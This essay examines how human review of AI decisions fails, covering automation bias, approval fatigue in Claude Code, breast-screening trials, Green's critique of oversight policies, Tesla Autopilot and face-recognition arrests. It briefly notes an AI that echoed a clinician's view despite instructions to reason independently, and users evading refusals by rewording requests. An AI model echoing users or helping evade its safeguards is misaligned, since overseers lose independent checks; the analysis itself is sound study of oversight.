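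Adding more reviewers doesn't always help. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an earlier experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of them on average. Taking the majority view of seven students raised the miss rate, because a majority improves on its members only if each is right more than half the time. For example, if three reviewers each independently catch 40% of errors, the chance that at least two catch a given error is 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6, or about 35%. An office that investigated whenever any one reviewer objected would catch more errors, but it would also investigate more needless objections.

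Epping and colleagues also found evidence of the effect in real work, on a commercial platform where people label medical images for payouts tied to a leaderboard. They kept the share of cancerous cells in the ordinary workload at 20% but varied the share among the images that came with feedback. They also varied whether labellers gave a yes-or-no answer or a probability. Labellers missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images showed one than when 20% did, so the expectations they had formed affected what they reported. Asking for probabilities also reduced misses.

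### Habit and time pressure

Reviewers who have to approve a long series of harmless requests tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with fatigue, but testers who clicked through quickly from the start may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would explain part of it.

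Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either used a mode that skips permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. It also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off, so users in those sessions have few, if any, prompts to review.

Yet users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a task. Some of these developers may simply want something else rather than have caught an error, but the rate does suggest that people who approve individual commands with little scrutiny will still read a request that concerns what they are trying to build. The benefits agency's senior officer might likewise read more carefully if asked to approve a new rule for ranking claims instead of another sixty files.

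Experimental evidence that time pressure causes missed errors is thin, though it is the most obvious explanation. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between searches with and without strict time limits. They suggest that researchers may have set tight deadlines mostly for easier tasks, which would hide any effect. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that Rohan Khera and colleagues, in an editorial on a different experiment with clinicians, wrote that everyday time pressure would probably make errors from automation bias worse, though they had not measured this.

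People may also hurry without being asked to. The clinicians who read knee scans spent an average of 14 seconds on each scan without the AI and 9.4 seconds with it, and non-specialists accounted for nearly all of the time saved. Giving reviewers more time may therefore help less than managers hope if reviewers don't use it. This doesn't excuse extreme cases such as Cigna's, where doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim will miss errors.

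### Convincing evidence

Reviewers depend on what the tool shows them, and a wrong answer can come with persuasive support. The citations in CORA's answers are the clearest example. Explanations have a similar weakness. In the experiment that prompted Khera's editorial, clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7% when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI. Adding explanations raised it only to 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

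People trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had received AI training. Those who saw error-free chatbot advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, while those who saw advice containing errors scored 73.3%. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have reduced the effect of the errors.

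Errors of omission are even harder to catch, because the reviewer has nothing to disagree with. Kunar and colleagues trained volunteers to look for cancers in mammograms with software that drew a box around suspicious areas. A correct box helped, but misses rose sharply when the box was in the wrong place or when there was a cancer and no box. The volunteers seem to have assumed that no box meant there was nothing to find. A fraud officer could easily make the same mistake with a half-page summary that leaves out the cleaner's three employers.

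### Loss of skill

People need some independent ability to overrule a tool, and they may lose it if they stop practising. The best-known evidence comes from clinics in Poland, where Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 colonoscopies, as The Decoder reports. Nineteen experienced doctors at four centres performed these procedures without AI, some before the centres began using AI routinely and some after. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

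This share fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, about a fifth. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network, so the true decline could be small or large. Exposure to AI still predicted lower detection after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The researchers could not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and other things at the four centres may have changed over the same period. The study also covered only one AI system. Romańczyk told Fortune that the results were a surprise and speculated that over-reliance was part of the cause (Rogelberg, 2025). If he is right, long experience did not protect these doctors, and newcomers who learn the job with AI may start with less skill to fall back on.

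The study measured how well doctors found adenomas without AI, and did not test whether they had become worse at catching the AI's mistakes. It is reasonable to infer that they had, because a doctor who has become worse at spotting adenomas is less likely to notice one the software missed.

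## Whether to improve human review or rely on other checks

An organisation whose reviewers miss many errors can redesign the review to catch more, or rely on reviewers less. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) argues for relying on them less. Of the 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals he surveyed, 20 restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed that staff may use their own discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human input. His argument concerns the review of single outputs, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a risk score, not the oversight of a whole programme.

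His argument runs as follows:

1. People cannot reliably do what these policies ask, which is to notice when a tool is wrong and override it for the better.
2. Policymakers assume that people can, so the policies make flawed tools look safe enough to use.
3. The policies also move blame from the leaders and vendors who chose a tool to the front-line staff who operate it.
4. An agency should therefore have to justify using a tool at all, and show evidence that its human oversight works, before it gets permission to start.

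### Whether people can do what the policies ask

Some of Green's evidence comes from real use. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode a tool's recommendation to release a defendant, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Green also gives a counterexample from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors. Together with the catch rates from recent experiments, his evidence makes a good case that human review is unreliable as organisations usually arrange it.

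The failure of existing arrangements for human review doesn't show that better ones would fail too. Green calls this an open empirical question and expects some improvement, but he doubts that training and design can fix the problem completely. Agencies usually adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Judging a prediction can be harder than making one, especially when the tool's reasoning is obscure.

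### Getting reviewers to think before they agree

One family of remedies, called cognitive forcing functions, interrupts people before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photos of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting substitute. One group recorded its own answer before seeing a simulated AI's suggestion, a second waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third saw it only on request. All three got the same explanations as a comparison group that saw everything at once.

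On average, the forcing designs reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions, but those suggestions still led participants to make some mistakes they would have avoided on their own. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The benefit was larger for participants who enjoy effortful thinking, so adding such a step might mainly improve the work of an agency's most motivated reviewers.

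The forcing designs also made people less likely to follow the tool's correct suggestions, according to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). Participants may have become more suspicious without getting much better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Such designs do not always reduce over-reliance either. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

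Asking for the reviewer's view first is probably still the easiest of these designs to defend, because it leaves a record of what she thought before seeing the AI's opinion. But a trial with 70 clinicians did not show that the order matters much. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and Chen), diagnostic accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the clinician did, compared with 75% with the usual resources. Both versions ended with an AI-written synthesis of the two opinions, which may have helped as much as the order did.

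The trial also found that when the AI answered second, it often echoed the clinician, although it was instructed to reason independently. A second opinion from an AI that has read the first is therefore worth much less than it appears. The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output fully covered the clinician's three initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first.

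The benefits agency would face a further difficulty because its officers see the score before they open a file. For the senior officer to form an independent first view, the agency would have to hide the score from her and mix flagged files with ordinary ones. Reading the ordinary files would take extra time, but it would also show how often she objects to claims the program did not flag.

Prompts to reflect require fewer resources. Medicine and aviation already use checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and requirements to name an alternative explanation, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical studies in which such interruptions improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias did. But too many interruptions can add mental load and worsen performance. A prompt such as "What else could explain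 these wages?" might help with the cleaner's file, but by the sixtieth file of the day the reviewer could easily click past it without thinking.

### Explanations and confidence displays

*AI Watchdog* describes five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task unaided. This seems a useful design rule for developers, who long hoped that reviewers would spot errors if they could see a tool's reasons. An officer can easily find the error if the screen shows the cleaner's three sets of payslips beside her score. A list of forty weighted factors would give the officer more to read without making the score quicker to check.

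Explanations can also fail to help reviewers when the AI's suggestions are biased. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases. Biased suggestions markedly reduced that benefit, and showing the model's step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

The broadest evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. The later *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did associate explanations with larger gains over people working alone, but it compared different experiments, so other differences between them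 may explain the link. An explanation can also raise average performance by persuading people to follow a tool that is usually right, without helping them catch its errors.

Buçinca and colleagues also included a confidence display, which showed one comparison group a message such as "The AI is X% confident" whenever the AI was unsure. They classed this group with the one that saw only explanations, and people in the forcing groups relied less on wrong suggestions than people in these two groups. Confidence figures may be more useful for deciding which cases a second person should review.

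### Two readers for the riskiest scans

The best evidence for dividing the work this way comes from breast screening. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, but many countries don't have enough radiologists to sustain this, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. Readers may look at hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, and people tend to miss rare targets under these conditions.

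Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes. If about one examination in ten scores 10, 100 examinations need 110 readings instead of 200, a saving of 45%. The actual saving was 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

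*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results after two years of follow-up. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's final screening. These include cancers that screening missed.

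| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial therefore found a larger share of cancers with far less reading and no increase in false alarms. The result for interval cancers is weaker than headlines about "fewer missed cancers" imply. There were 82 with the new process and 93 without it, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so the new process passed narrowly. The lead author acknowledged in Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the trial was too small to show superiority on this measure. Detection of in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, did not improve.

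MASAI does not really contradict Green, because it avoids the task he thinks people do badly. The radiologists still read every examination and made the decision themselves, rather than approving or rejecting a finished diagnosis. The AI influenced how many of them read each examination and where they looked. Their employers could also find out who had been right, since a missed cancer usually becomes apparent, whereas a benefits agency rarely learns about fraud in the files it never opened.

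The routing can also go wrong. In the study that compared two versions of the AI model, both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, the rest would have gone to a single reader. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found by screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version, so a software update can change which women get a second reader even if the rule stays the same.

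*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish project, ScreenTrustCAD, which kept both radiologists and added the AI as a third reader. The radiologists could not see the AI's result, and a high enough AI score sent an examination to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement performed better than conventional reading, and it keeps the readers' mistakes more independent than MASAI's does. But it doesn't reduce the radiologists' initial reading, so a country short of radiologists might prefer MASAI's.

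Many Swedish regions have started using AI in breast cancer screening, and in November 2026 England launched a £10 million trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, has said that researchers still need to study later screening rounds and cost-effectiveness (Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*).

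There is much less evidence for simply limiting each reviewer's workload. MASAI cut the reading load without loss of accuracy, but so many things changed at once that nobody can attribute the result to the lighter load. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) treats time as a limited resource to divide among decisions, because earlier experiments linked time pressure and mental load to people sticking too closely to the first answer they see. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades and on places where the AI tended to award points wrongly. The benefits agency can't determine from these studies whether thirty files a day is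 too many, so it would have to measure that itself.

### When people and AI do better together

MASAI looks unusual beside the experiments pooled in a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did clearly better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is the difference in standard deviations). But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

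The loss was concentrated where the AI was stronger. When the AI alone outperformed people alone, the combination fell well short of the AI (g = −0.54), but when people were stronger, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
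| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves, while people who can barely spot a fake review, for example, can't tell which of the AI's answers to reject. This supports Green's worry, since agencies tend to buy tools that outperform their staff.

Later evidence shows the same pattern on average. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, which suggested that newer systems might have solved the problem. Their 2026 analysis makes that less likely. It covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis, and finds a similar gain over people alone (g = 0.53) and a loss compared with the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). But only 171 of the 1,955 results allow the second comparison,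 because most experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also covers only generative AI, so the 2024 figures may be a better guide for a scoring program like the benefits agency's.

Human review can improve results even when the AI is strong. Clinicians who read knee scans with an AI's help did better than either they or the AI alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) offers an explanation. Suppose the final decision differs from the AI's answer only when the person disagreed with it. The combination then beats the AI if people correct more errors than they introduce, and it beats the people if the AI corrects more of their errors than it causes. Both can happen if people and AI make mistakes on different cases, even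 when people trust the AI too much. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues also found what they call a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger AI discourages people from correcting it.

Dividing a task between people and AI in advance, as in MASAI, may help. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the task this way, too few to establish a benefit. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results on both comparisons, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove cause. MASAI had no group in which the AI read alone, so its results can't show that the radiologists and the AI together beat the AI alone.

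These averages also usually count every error equally, so they can undervalue a reviewer who prevents the few errors that would make someone lose their home. Green's claim that people cannot reliably oversee these tools therefore holds as a default when reviewers approve a stronger tool's finished decisions, but it is too strong when people do a different part of the work or have information the tool lacks.

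### Whether human review makes flawed tools acceptable

Green's best example of false reassurance is a 2016 case from Wisconsin. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence can't improve sentencing, so there is no reason to use it.

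He also shows agencies citing human review to defend their algorithms. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but described it as only a "second opinion" when people raised concerns. Allegheny County expected "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" from its tool because staff would use their discretion.

These cases show that officials cite human review when critics question a tool. Finding out whether they would otherwise have rejected the tool would require a comparison with similar agencies that had no such policy. The policy's effect probably depends on what else the rules require. Where a US agency can avoid the high-impact label by citing an officer's role, the officer's presence removes other safeguards. The Commission rejects that reasoning in its draft guidelines for the AI Act, so Green's objection is much weaker there.

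He also points out that better review cannot prevent the harm some tools do when they work as intended, such as making it easy for police to track everyone in a crowd. A reviewer who removed every false match would leave the tracking in place and make the system harder to oppose.

### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how blame for a machine's failure settles on the nearest human operator, even if that person had limited control. She called this a "moral crumple zone" because the operator protects the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

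The death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian struck by an Uber test car in Tempe in 2018, is a common example. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and had reduced the crew from two people to one. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

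Vasquez was partly to blame, since the brakes worked and investigators concluded that she had been watching her phone. But Uber had given one person a monotonous job, removed the colleague who might have noticed her inattention, and switched off a system that might have braked for her. Prosecutors treated her lapse as a crime, while the company's choices were addressed through safety recommendations.

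Green describes a similar pattern in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have done better work, but they weren't the ones who had chosen such an error-prone tool.

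Defenders of human oversight can reply that a named person takes more care. An officer who knows she will have to answer for her signature has a reason to open the file, which may go unread if nobody is responsible. The automation research Green cites gives this some support, because operators can lose their sense of control and responsibility when a machine does most of the work. Direct evidence that naming a reviewer helps catch errors is harder to find.

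The reply is persuasive only if the reviewer has the time and power to act differently. Even then, fear of blame might only make her avoid the kind of mistake her manager notices. The same reasoning about motivation applies to the manager, who can change the daily quota. An agency that wants responsibility to encourage care should name the person who set the workload and accepted the tool's risks, as well as the person who signed the file. The US requirement for an official to sign the risk acceptance is a step in that direction.

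### Three alternatives to relying on reviewers

Green proposes institutional review before launch. An agency would first check whether the use crosses a "red line", meaning that it should be banned however accurate the tool is. It would then consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. If the decision needs little judgement and the tool is reliable, the agency can rely mostly on the tool, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the tool is unreliable, people should decide alone. In the mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency should add the tool only if experiments show that it improves their decisions.

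Under this test, the benefits agency might let its program, if well tested, rank claims by their resemblance to past fraud, because that is a prediction. A person would still decide whether to stop someone's rent money, because that means weighing the evidence of fraud against the harm to a tenant. The agency would try out the review process, first with members of the public and then with fraud officers, and publish a report for approval. Since 2018, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have similarly needed the council's approval, after a public report and meeting, before using surveillance technology.

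A second option is automated screening, in which software clears or blocks routine cases and people handle the exceptions. For example, Anthropic replaced most approval prompts with an automated check. MASAI used a more cautious version in which a radiologist still saw every scan. The third option is not to deploy the tool.

| Option | Cost | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional review | High before launch, in staff time and experiments; low per case | Delays the launch, but not each decision | Leaders justify the tool in public, and an elected body can refuse it |
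| Automated screening with exceptions | Low per case, plus the cost of checking samples | Fast for routine cases | Weak unless someone answers for the cases that no person saw |
| Not deploying | No new system, but the agency forgoes savings and any gain in accuracy | As slow as the existing process | Staff and managers answer for their own decisions |

Institutional review provides the most accountability of the three, but it cannot catch an individual mistake. A council could examine the fraud program for months without learning that the cleaner has three jobs. The review also depends on the people doing it, and a council that wants the savings may approve a poor tool. Green's plan doesn't remove reviewers altogether, and it includes monitoring them after launch.

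Automated screening performs best on speed and routine cost, and worst when the software is confidently wrong, because those cases never reach a person. The law also complicates its use. An article on epocrates, a medical reference service, describes a proposal for AI to perform some medical tasks without a doctor, but notes that regulation and liability still assume a supervising human. Two of the proposal's four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care.

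Refusing to deploy is the only remedy for a tool that is harmful even when accurate. For other tools, refusing can do harm, because people working alone also make mistakes, and AI usually improved on their performance in the pooled experiments. An agency that rejects a tool can still make other improvements. The benefits agency could correct its wage records and keep paying people during investigations, which would protect the cleaner with or without a fraud score.

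For a tool with serious effects, it makes sense to decide first whether to use it, then automate or route the routine work as far as test results justify, and save reviewers' time for cases where they have information the tool lacks. Few agencies would have the resources for full institutional review of every small program, so Green would require it only above some threshold of seriousness.

### Review that adds no accuracy

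Even if experiments showed that the senior officer adds nothing to the fraud program's accuracy, there would still be reasons to have a person decide about the cleaner's rent money. Philosophers and lawyers usually appeal to dignity (the state should treat her as someone with reasons of her own, not only as a member of a risk group), legitimacy (people accept a loss more readily from a process they regard as fair), and the right to be heard before an official takes something away.

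Green draws on several versions of this case. Reuben Binns argues that justice in individual cases needs human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. A program can compare the cleaner with past cases, but it can't decide that the rules didn't foresee someone like her. Studies have also found that people see algorithmic decisions as less fair and trustworthy, and feel dehumanised when an algorithm evaluates them. But Aziz Huq doubts that a general right to a human decision would be wise.

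If human review makes decisions less accurate, some people will lose their rent money to a reviewer's mistake, and it is hard to tell them that the process respected their dignity. The dignity argument for human review is therefore strongest when a decision depends on judgement or mercy, and weakest when it depends on a fact that a program can establish more reliably, such as whether a form arrived before a deadline.

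This case doesn't justify nominal oversight either. If someone signs the decision without opening the file, the cleaner gets no hearing, and the signature may be more insulting than an openly automated letter because it falsely implies that someone considered her. If the purpose is to hear her, the agency has to contact her before it stops the payments, and the person she speaks to must be able to change the result. Leaving this to an appeal would put the burden on her after the harm had begun.

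## Limits on what a tool may be used for

A use limit can spare reviewers some work by ruling out certain harms in advance. For example, if a fraud-detection program has no link to the payment system, its score can't stop a cleaner's rent money by itself, so no reviewer has to step in to prevent that.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The provider might state the intended purpose of the benefits program as "ranking open housing-benefit claims for checks by trained fraud officers". This statement alone doesn't restrict anyone, but it becomes a use limit when the provider forbids other uses in the contract, or when the agency gives accounts only to fraud officers. A deployer can also set a narrower limit than the provider's, for example by not using the program on claims by people in hospital.

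Article 3 of the AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as something that can result from interaction with other systems as well as from predictable human behaviour. For example, the agency's database might pass the scores to the housing department, whose software then moves the cleaner down the waiting list for a flat, although no official decided to use the scores that way.

A provider can also foresee more misuse as it gains experience. Before launch, the software company might not have thought of the housing department. Once two cities have reported the problem, the company can hardly tell a third that the misuse was unforeseeable.

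### Written and enforced limits

A written limit works only if people know about it and obey it, while a limit enforced by the tool or the systems around it applies even to users who have never read the rules.

| Limit | How an organisation sets it | How people evade it, or how it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Contract or usage policy (written) | The provider lists forbidden uses and can end the contract after a breach | The provider often can't see what customers do, and may relax its terms for an important one |
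| Agency rule (written) | Managers issue a policy, and supervisors check some cases | Staff find a way to comply on paper, or keep no records that would reveal a breach |
| Access control (enforced) | An administrator opens accounts only for certain roles | Colleagues share logins, or keep their access after changing jobs |
| Location or speed restriction (enforced) | The developer ties a function to map data or a sensor | The map is out of date, or the user fools the sensor |
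| Refusal (enforced) | The developer trains a model to decline certain requests, or adds a filter | Users reword the request or split it into harmless-looking parts |
| Age check (enforced) | The service asks for a birth date, an identity document or a face scan | Children enter a false date or borrow an adult's account |

Software can only enforce what it can measure, and the measurement is often a poor stand-in for what the developer cares about. Tesla wanted drivers to pay attention while its cars steered themselves, but its older cars checked for pressure on the steering wheel. InsideEVs describes how drivers could pass the check by jamming an orange or a ball into the wheel.

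Enforced limits probably also tend to loosen over time. Users complain when the software refuses a legitimate request, but nobody reports the harms that the limits prevented. A manager who hears only the complaints will be tempted to add exceptions.

### Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver has to supervise the system constantly. Tesla wrote in its manual that Autosteer was meant for controlled-access highways, which have slip roads and no crossings, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere.

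The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated whether Tesla did enough to keep drivers engaged. The closing report, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), covers 956 crashes. Investigators set aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash had nothing to do with the investigation. They sorted the other 467 into three groups:

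- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.
- In 145, the car left the road in low-traction conditions, such as on a wet surface.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had disengaged Autosteer by accident.

The second group involves a use limit most directly, because Tesla recommended against using the system in such conditions but didn't prevent it. These counts show what kinds of misuse Tesla's warnings and controls had failed to stop, but determining whether Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving would require comparing crashes per mile.

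NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse of Tesla's Autopilot apparently played a role. It put much of the blame on the mismatch between weak controls on how drivers used Autopilot and the confidence they gained in it because it was easy to switch on and did a lot of the driving. The agency had already rejected the idea that driver misuse rules out a defect in the car, according to The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation*.

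In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, covering every model with any version of Autopilot. The official subject of the recall was "Autopilot Controls Insufficient to Prevent Misuse". According to the recall report, reproduced by Advanced Driving Hub, the remedy was a software update with more controls and alerts to "further encourage" drivers to pay attention. Teslarati reports that the update added checks when drivers use Autosteer away from controlled-access highways or approach traffic controls, and that it suspends Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly fail to show they are paying attention.

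The extra checks away from highways imply that the software, at least on some hardware, can detect what kind of road the car is on. Tesla could presumably have used the same information to stop Autosteer from switching on there. Instead, it left the road restriction as a written limit and added enforcement of the requirement that drivers pay attention. By July 2025 it had updated 98.6% of the cars, according to figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025). That percentage measures installations, not whether the remedy works, which NHTSA opened a separate inquiry to examine in April 2024.

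A jury considered the same weakness in a case about a fatal crash. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV with a couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly hurt her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025), so it wasn't the kind of road Tesla said Autosteer was meant for.

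Tesla argued that McGee was entirely at fault, but in August 2025 the jurors found Tesla 33% responsible. They awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal is before the Eleventh Circuit.

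The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to throw out the judgment against Tesla or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. That is true, but it is compatible with the verdict, since a driver can be mainly to blame without being the only one at fault. The driver's share of the blame is more relevant to the size of the punitive damages.

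The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argues more persuasively that the verdict would impose a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. A carmaker can't easily plan for whichever safeguard a future jury thinks it should have added. But if industry practice defined the duty, manufacturers that all tell drivers to observe a limit could defend themselves by showing that none of them enforces it.

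### Police face recognition

Tesla could have built its restriction on roads into the car, but police departments' main limit on face recognition is harder to enforce because it concerns what detectives do after they use the software. A detective uploads a picture of a suspect, often from a security camera, and the software searches a database for similar faces. It can return candidates even if the culprit isn't in the database. Many departments therefore have a written rule that a match is only a lead and that officers need other evidence before making an arrest.

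*Arrested by AI* (The Washington Post, 2025) examined whether police follow rules against arresting people on a facial recognition match alone. It identified 75 departments that use the technology and obtained arrest records from 40, of which 23 gave enough detail to judge. Fifteen of the 23 had arrested people after a match without independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". Departments that keep good records and release them may not be typical, so 15 out of 23 can't be taken as a national rate, but departments with poor records are probably not much more careful.

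The case of Christopher Gatlin shows how several written limits can fail one after another. In 2021, detectives in the St. Louis area were looking for two men who had beaten a security guard on a train platform. They had a blurry image of one attacker, wearing a hood and a surgical mask that covered part of his face. The manual for their facial recognition program specified high-quality images, but the software accepted this one and returned several names, including Gatlin's. The city's policy called the results "nonscientific" and barred using them as the sole basis for any decision.

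The detectives then showed six photographs to the guard, who had a brain injury and had told them he remembered almost nothing. He first pointed to another man, and one of the detectives steered him towards Gatlin. The resulting identification looked like corroboration. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. Prosecutors dropped the charges in March 2024 after a judge excluded the identification.

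Even an honest line-up supports the software's match less than it seems to. The software selects people who look like the culprit, so a witness may well pick the same innocent person for the same reason. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, told The Washington Post that police may in effect trick witnesses in this way. A detective who compares the two photographs by eye can make the same mistake. Bank records, phone locations and fingerprints are more independent checks because they don't depend on what the suspect looks like.

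People can also miss a written limit when information passes between organisations. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Someone on a national mailing list for investigators had run a picture from the bank through face recognition and sent back her name. According to Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the bank's investigator told the first police force that the name came from face recognition software, but told two others only that somebody had "recognized" her. Officers in those two forces had no obvious reason to apply a rule about face recognition. An app such as Mobile Fortify, which gives officers a match on the street, leaves them even less time to look for other evidence.

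In January 2025, the Post counted eight known wrongful arrests. Yu and Wessler's 2026 list has 14, but it leaves out Jason Vernau, whom the Post included, and Alain Vizcay Osorio, who is suing a detective in Kentucky. Adding both makes 16. Vernau's case is unusual because the software identified him correctly. He was a customer cashing a legitimate cheque, and the bank had sent police the wrong clip. A detective who checked the time of the transaction would have caught the bank's error.

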